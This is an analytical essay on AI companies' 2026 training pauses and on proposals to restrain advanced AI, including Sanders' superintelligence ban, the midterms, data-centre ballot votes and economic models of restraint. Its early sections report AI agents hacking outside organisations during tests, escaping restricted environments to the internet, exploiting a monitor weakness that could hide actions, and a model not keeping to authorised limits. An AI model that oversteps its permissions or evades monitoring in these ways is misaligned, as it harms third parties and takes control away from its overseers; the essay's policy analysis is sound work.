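AI companies also held back some of their work in 2026, when they had more to lose than ever. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone.

The first pauses followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The incidents led more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter asking the American government to help develop a way to slow the most advanced AI if necessary.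 Some people in the industry saw the companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter (Fortune, 2026).

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The November delay affects pre-training, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

| | What stopped | For how long | What resumed or continued |
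|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, from July** | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Most reinforcement learning by 1 September |
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run began again on 28 August |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, with internet access restricted |
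| **OpenAI, from 28 September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Sales of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| **Anthropic, from November** | Pre-training of its next model; general release of some advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | Smaller research projects |

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The second began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down before resuming training.

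Most of the evidence that these repairs worked comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had repaired the safeguards for its live systems, but that they had not verified this.

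Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended only the riskier training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises. Some of these environments were still suspended on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

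Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice than pausing training for a few weeks, because OpenAI had nearly finished the model and planned to release it in October. Its researchers had warned that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. But a product that disobeys its users may be hard to sell, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

### Anthropic's delay in November

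In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on the risks can keep up. He gave AI's rapid progress since the summer as one reason. He repeated the message when Anthropic went public on 19 November. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes his comparison with a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now travel at 200: "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour". That would still be 50% faster than before. Amodei also said that the company would direct more of its staff's talent towards "double- and triple-checking" that its systems were safe, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

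Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The company has moved dozens of people from improving its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

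The six-week pause will delay Anthropic by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing updates to its best models in the preceding months. Still, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead.

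For shareholders, the direct cost of waiting is modest. If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors required a 10 per cent return, the company would lose about 1.1 per cent of its value, or $14 billion at its price of about $1.3 trillion in late November. The larger danger is that customers leave for a rival with a better model, but investors do not seem to have been very worried about this. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, although they were recovering from a fall the week before.

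A reputation for caution can also help a company commercially. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Fortune described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. Recruits and goodwill may therefore have made up for some of what the companies gave up by pausing.

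### Two proposals on one day

Amodei's essay of 30 November also proposed a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He proposed five requirements instead:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
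- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- A regulator could stop companies from training or releasing models that lacked adequate safeguards.

The fourth requirement is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one without human guidance. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts work on safety and security. It will apply as soon as the company finishes training its next advanced model, but 14 days is short compared with the months it takes to develop one.

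A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under it, a company would have to show that it could control the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

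OpenAI wants to track capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. But laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that OpenAI also didn't specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

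Like OpenAI's 2019 cap on returns, the ceiling on superintelligence applies to an outcome that has not happened yet, and the company can support it today without withdrawing a product. But OpenAI wants the whole industry to accept the ceiling, which would remove one of the reasons Altman gave for dropping the cap.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. Some critics distrust the companies' motives. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. Holding back competitors may be part of the motive, but a company that wanted only that would have little reason to delay its own model first.

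The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He supports much of the proposed law but argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that the example is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, a six-week delay makes little difference to the risk, however much it costs the company.

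### Why the five limits changed

The five limits may have been changed because the technology had become too valuable to restrict, competitors had caught up, a new government had taken over, or the rules had been badly made. Nobody who changed them claimed that the original harm had turned out to be small, so none of the limits seems to have become unnecessary.

Visible value explains less about why these limits were dropped than one might expect. OpenAI had no profits to distribute when it removed the cap, Google's first new contracts were tiny for a company of its size, and the American order required only paperwork. OpenAI's investors cared about profits they expected later, which fits the objection from capitalization better than the claim that resistance begins when the payoff arrives.

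The executive order is the clearest case of a limit ended by a change of government. Six months before any known model reached the threshold, Trump's party had promised to revoke the order, and he did so on his first day in office. California then used the same threshold in a stricter law, although AI had become more valuable in the meantime. The difference in politics therefore explains the two outcomes better than the rise in AI's value does.

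It is unclear whether politics or competition led Google to give way. Its rivals had begun to accept military work while Biden was president, which suggests competition was the cause, but Google waited until two weeks after Trump took office. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic faced the same government as Google and many of the same competitors, so neither pressure made giving way inevitable.

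**Competitors' progress** was Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its promise to pause, and the new wording fits that reason, since the remaining commitment depends on having a lead. But in November Anthropic delayed a model even though it had not promised to and had described the race as close. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down alone. Competition evidently did not prevent a short delay, but it may have made the company unwilling to accept a rule that could force a long one, because a company that chooses its own pause can end it when a rival pulls ahead.

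The European case is the best test of whether **flaws in the rule** lead to delay, because the same Act imposed duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for both sets of duties to be delayed. The duties on general-purpose models, for which the Commission had published a code of practice, began on time that August, though the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which had no finished standards. This suggests that the missing standards contributed a good deal to the postponement.

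But the late standards explain only part of the delay. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties soon after the standards were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates. Legislators fixed those dates instead, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. If legislators postpone the duties again after the standards are finished, the lack of standards will no longer be a good explanation.

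Anthropic's next decision comes sooner, in January, when it must judge whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pre-training. Rivals may be releasing better models at the time. Extending the delay under that pressure would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If Anthropic goes ahead, the evaluators now working inside the company will be better able than its shareholders to judge whether the safeguards were ready.

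## What this means for restraining more advanced AI

Anthropic can decide for itself in January whether to train its next model. Many people would rather have governments make such decisions, and make them soon, because they expect AI to become harder to restrain. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can give up a technology more easily before it pays than after.
2. Most of AI's value has not yet arrived.
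3. Governments can therefore still restrain AI, but only for a limited time.

The historical cases partly support the first step. Blinding lasers, for example, were much easier to give up than German nuclear power. But most of the major air powers abandoned the ban on bombing before aircraft had proved their worth. The first step holds best for users, who have nothing to lose until a product reaches them, and less well for owners and for states that expect to lead.

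The second step holds for some people but not others. Even on generous assumptions, expected growth accounts for about 85 per cent of Anthropic's share price, so its owners are still waiting for most of what they paid for. But the nearly 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week already get value from it that they could lose.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both steps are true. A ban with a 10 per cent chance of passing this year and a 5 per cent chance next year would be easier to pass now but unlikely in either year. Restraint also remains possible after the payoff arrives. Governments phased out CFCs after decades of use, once they had evidence of harm and a substitute.

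### Products, new models and superintelligence

The argument also treats AI as one technology that starts to deliver value on one date. Governments could restrain at least three different things: the products people already use, the next frontier models, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in most cognitive fields.

The early period is over for products already in use. A government that withdrew ChatGPT would take a benefit away from more than a billion people, many of whom would notice the same day. It could still forbid particular uses, and most users would lose little.

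The next frontier models have few users outside the companies that build them, but many people have plans that depend on them. Anthropic's owners are counting on years of very fast growth, which the company would struggle to achieve with its current models. Customers who expect regular improvements may also experience a pause as a loss.

A pause on new AI models would still leave people with today's models as a substitute. Good substitutes did more than anything else to help governments give up technologies already in use. If only one company paused, its customers could move to a rival with a better model. They could not do that if every company paused, so each company could lose less business under an industry-wide rule than by pausing alone.

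Superintelligence has no users, so banning it would take away nothing that most voters have now. But companies would probably approach it by improving ordinary models. A ban would start to restrict them at a level of capability that nobody knows how to measure, and customers might already be waiting for the first model to reach it.

### Why the share price doesn't show the value of superintelligence

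Investors may already have paid for a chance at superintelligence, but a share price doesn't show how much, because it combines everything they expect from a company. Suppose one investor values Anthropic's ordinary business at $1.4 trillion and its chance of superintelligence at $100 billion, while another values them at $700 billion and $800 billion. Both would value the company at $1.5 trillion, but a ban on superintelligence alone would cost the first investor 7 per cent of that value and the second 53 per cent.

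Even if everyone agreed on $100 billion, we could not tell how likely they thought superintelligence was. At a required return of 10 per cent a year, a 1 per cent chance of $26 trillion in ten years and a 10 per cent chance of $2.6 trillion in ten years are each worth about $100 billion today.

Share prices also leave out some of AI's most important effects. An AI that killed everyone would make all investments worthless, so fear of it gives nobody a reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else. Superintelligence could also be enormously valuable to the world but add little to share prices if investors expect governments to tax away or seize most of the profits.

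### When restraint would be worth its cost

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) addresses whether governments should restrain a technology, which is a separate question from whether they can. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

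Society should adopt the new technology in a sector when

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Suppose a sector would gain 20 a year from adoption and lose 6,000 if it were stuck after a disaster. People think there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, a 5 per cent chance that it arrives in any given year. The chance of a disaster this year is then 1 per cent. Half of the adopters would be stuck, so the expected loss is 30 a year, which is more than the gain, and the sector should wait. After 15 years without a disaster, people would put the chance that one is coming at about 11 per cent. The expected loss would fall to about 16 a year, which is less than the gain, and the sector should adopt.

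Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if its potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by waiting briefly.

Their illustration uses the same chances as the example above and assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and people discount the future at 4 per cent. Their formula then gives these dates:

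| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **First sectors should adopt** | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| **Advantage over the old technology in year 40** | 27% | 105% |
| **Share of sectors that should have adopted by year 40** | 78% | 30% |
| **All sectors should have adopted** | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In year 40 of the faster case, the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, but 70 per cent of sectors should still be waiting to adopt it. Restraint would be worthwhile but very hard to maintain, because firms and workers in those sectors could double their output by adopting the technology. If the model is right, rapid progress can make restraint both more desirable and less politically feasible.

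These dates depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5 per cent instead of 4, all sectors should adopt by about year 32 in the faster case and year 36 in the slower one, so the surprising result would disappear. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the potential damage is small. They advise caution about their conclusions, and the 59 years should not be taken as a forecast.

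Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allow it elsewhere.

The model fits AI products better than it fits the development of superintelligence. It assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, but AI companies use money from customers and investors to train new models. It also assumes that harm comes only from adoption, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) examines how to regulate risky research itself when the regulator doesn't know how a developer will learn about the risks. It finds that the best rule is a fixed tax on the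 research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation.

### Act now, wait, or accept that it is too late

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to act now, before the danger from AI grows. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar says it took only four years to get from the first ChatGPT to models that nobody can properly control. Neither mentions the benefits of AI, but an early ban would also come before many of those benefits arrive.

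In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from what lawyers call the pacing problem, that technology often changes faster than the law. They want governments to "maximize optionality", or keep as many choices open as possible. That also requires early action, but a government could prepare to inspect or stop AI projects without yet deciding which ones to stop.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather respond to harms as they become clear. In 2025 they argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, so people will have time to adapt. They also warned that strict limits based on speculative dangers could concentrate power in a few companies. Their approach avoids Collingridge's problem of regulating a harm that nobody can yet describe.

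Legislators have begun to respond to evidence of harm. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments. This supports waiting for such evidence as long as the early harms are small enough to recover from, but waiting is a poor strategy for superintelligence if the first clear evidence would be an irreversible disaster.

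Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize doubt that anyone can hold back a technology with overwhelming advantages. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence will fail whether it comes early or late. The record can't rule this out, because none of the cases clearly shows a state giving up an advantage that it believed to be both overwhelming and within reach.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

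Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. But the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

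The change matters because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could perhaps have argued that the model, already on sale, was illegal under the first definition. Under the second, the ban probably forbids nothing that anyone can build today.

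The Act also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Some existing models may already have one of these abilities, so this ban could apply immediately.

The pause would apply immediately. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the pause would generally cover AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the head of the new department would adjust this threshold each year. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, and probably low enough to cover GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered, or release new ones.

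Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically ban existing chatbots, so people could keep using them. But the bill's ban on modifying large models might stop companies from improving them. The Act therefore combines a limit on superintelligence, which would give up little for now, with a pause that would cause large losses from the first day. Congress could separate the two, and the limit on superintelligence would probably meet less resistance on its own.

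Under the bill, people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Even so, several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach".

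The Senate version (S. 5493) went to the commerce committee and the House version (H.R. 10538) to the oversight committee. Neither has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The midterm elections and the White House

The midterm elections of 3 November were "a huge sweep for Democrats", according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce the Act, has since asked her party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda.

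In an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll doesn't measure how many wanted a ban on superintelligence, because it combined AI with data centres and voters on either side could call the issue important.

Political spending did not protect the industry from these voters. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI.

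President Trump remains the largest obstacle to a federal limit. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes some measures on national security. In June he set up a voluntary process for companies to show models to the government before release. He could veto the Act, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

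Trump's main reason is international competition. Roll Call quotes him saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot". He also opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. The United States was in a similar position when it refused the seabed rules in 1982.

The Act's sponsors also want an international ban. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without one. An agreement with China would answer that objection, but it would be easier to reach if neither government were confident of winning.

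### What voters decided about data centres

Reports on the local votes give different totals because they use different lists and cover different periods. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 41 measures on 3 November, 40 of which were decided in favour of limiting data centres. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, reports six more measures voted on earlier in the year. Together these make up the 47 measures counted by McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, with 46 results in favour of limits.

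Engadget reports 45 measures for 3 November alone, based on a tracker from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which compiled its own list from several sources, including county election offices and local newspapers. The extra four are probably due to different choices about what to include.

Bonatesta counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the 27 restrictive measures that voters approved, though some headlines suggested that voters had banned data centres everywhere. In the other 13 places where the vote went against data centres, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped developers. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters decided not to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

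Many of the limits are also fairly narrow. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that several apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only for a set period, such as 180 days. Projects already approved may be exempt, because state law often protects rights that developers have acquired. Rockhopper made a similar argument against Italy.

Voters objected mainly to the local effects of data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and the noise of cooling systems. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Residents also wanted more say over large projects. Some may have feared advanced AI too, but they could have voted the same way without that fear.

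Opinion polls show the same opposition. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 per cent of people opposed data centres in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

These votes are weak evidence that people would give up AI itself. A town that refuses a data centre can go on using ChatGPT, and the developer can build somewhere else. But if enough towns refuse, companies will have less computing power for their next models. Sanders tried to link the two issues in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

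Local limits on new data centres may benefit the owners of existing ones. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to face less new competition and may charge higher rents. Limits on CFCs could raise producers' profits in the same way. Some owners of existing data centres may therefore come to support restrictions on new ones.

### What falling share prices change

The fall in AI shares since October could show how much investors fear restraint, if we knew how much of it restraint had caused. The calculation itself is simple:

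loss if a limit passes = fall in value ÷ rise in the chance that it passes.

If news raised the chance of a ban by three percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1 per cent, investors would expect the ban to cost them about a third of the company's value.

It is hard to find a day on which only the chance of a ban changed. When Sanders introduced his bill on 23 September, Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, and OpenAI is still private. Nvidia's investors also had Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to consider that week.

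The midterms are a more plausible cause of the fall. Steve Sostick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, told AFP that they "really turned the tide" by showing that voters disliked AI, according to The Standard. JM Financial wrote in a note, reported by NDTV Profit, that investors had changed their view of "the political permission to build". But Nvidia's shares had peaked four weeks before the vote, so the results can explain at most part of the fall.

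Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, but this is weak evidence too, because they were recovering from an earlier fall. Amodei also called for a federal law that day, but investors may have thought it unlikely to pass, or expected Anthropic to do well under it.

When AI companies' share prices fall, their owners have less to lose from a limit on more advanced AI. The companies also find it harder to raise money for lobbying and for their next models. But a company that trains fewer models for lack of money may speed up again when investors return.

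A larger crash could lead governments to protect the industry, as Congress protected Lockheed in 1971. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily and invested in one another, and the European Central Bank has warned that these links make the debts harder to assess. Governments could decline to intervene if the losses fell mainly on shareholders, but they would have a strong reason to keep AI companies in business if the losses threatened banks.

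The fall so far has probably had little effect either way. Trump was still rejecting "globalist regulation" of AI in mid-November, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed stricter rules at the end of the month. But if companies needed a rescue, a government could make its loans conditional on outside testing or a pause in training. It can't restrain them this way while private investors are willing to fund them.
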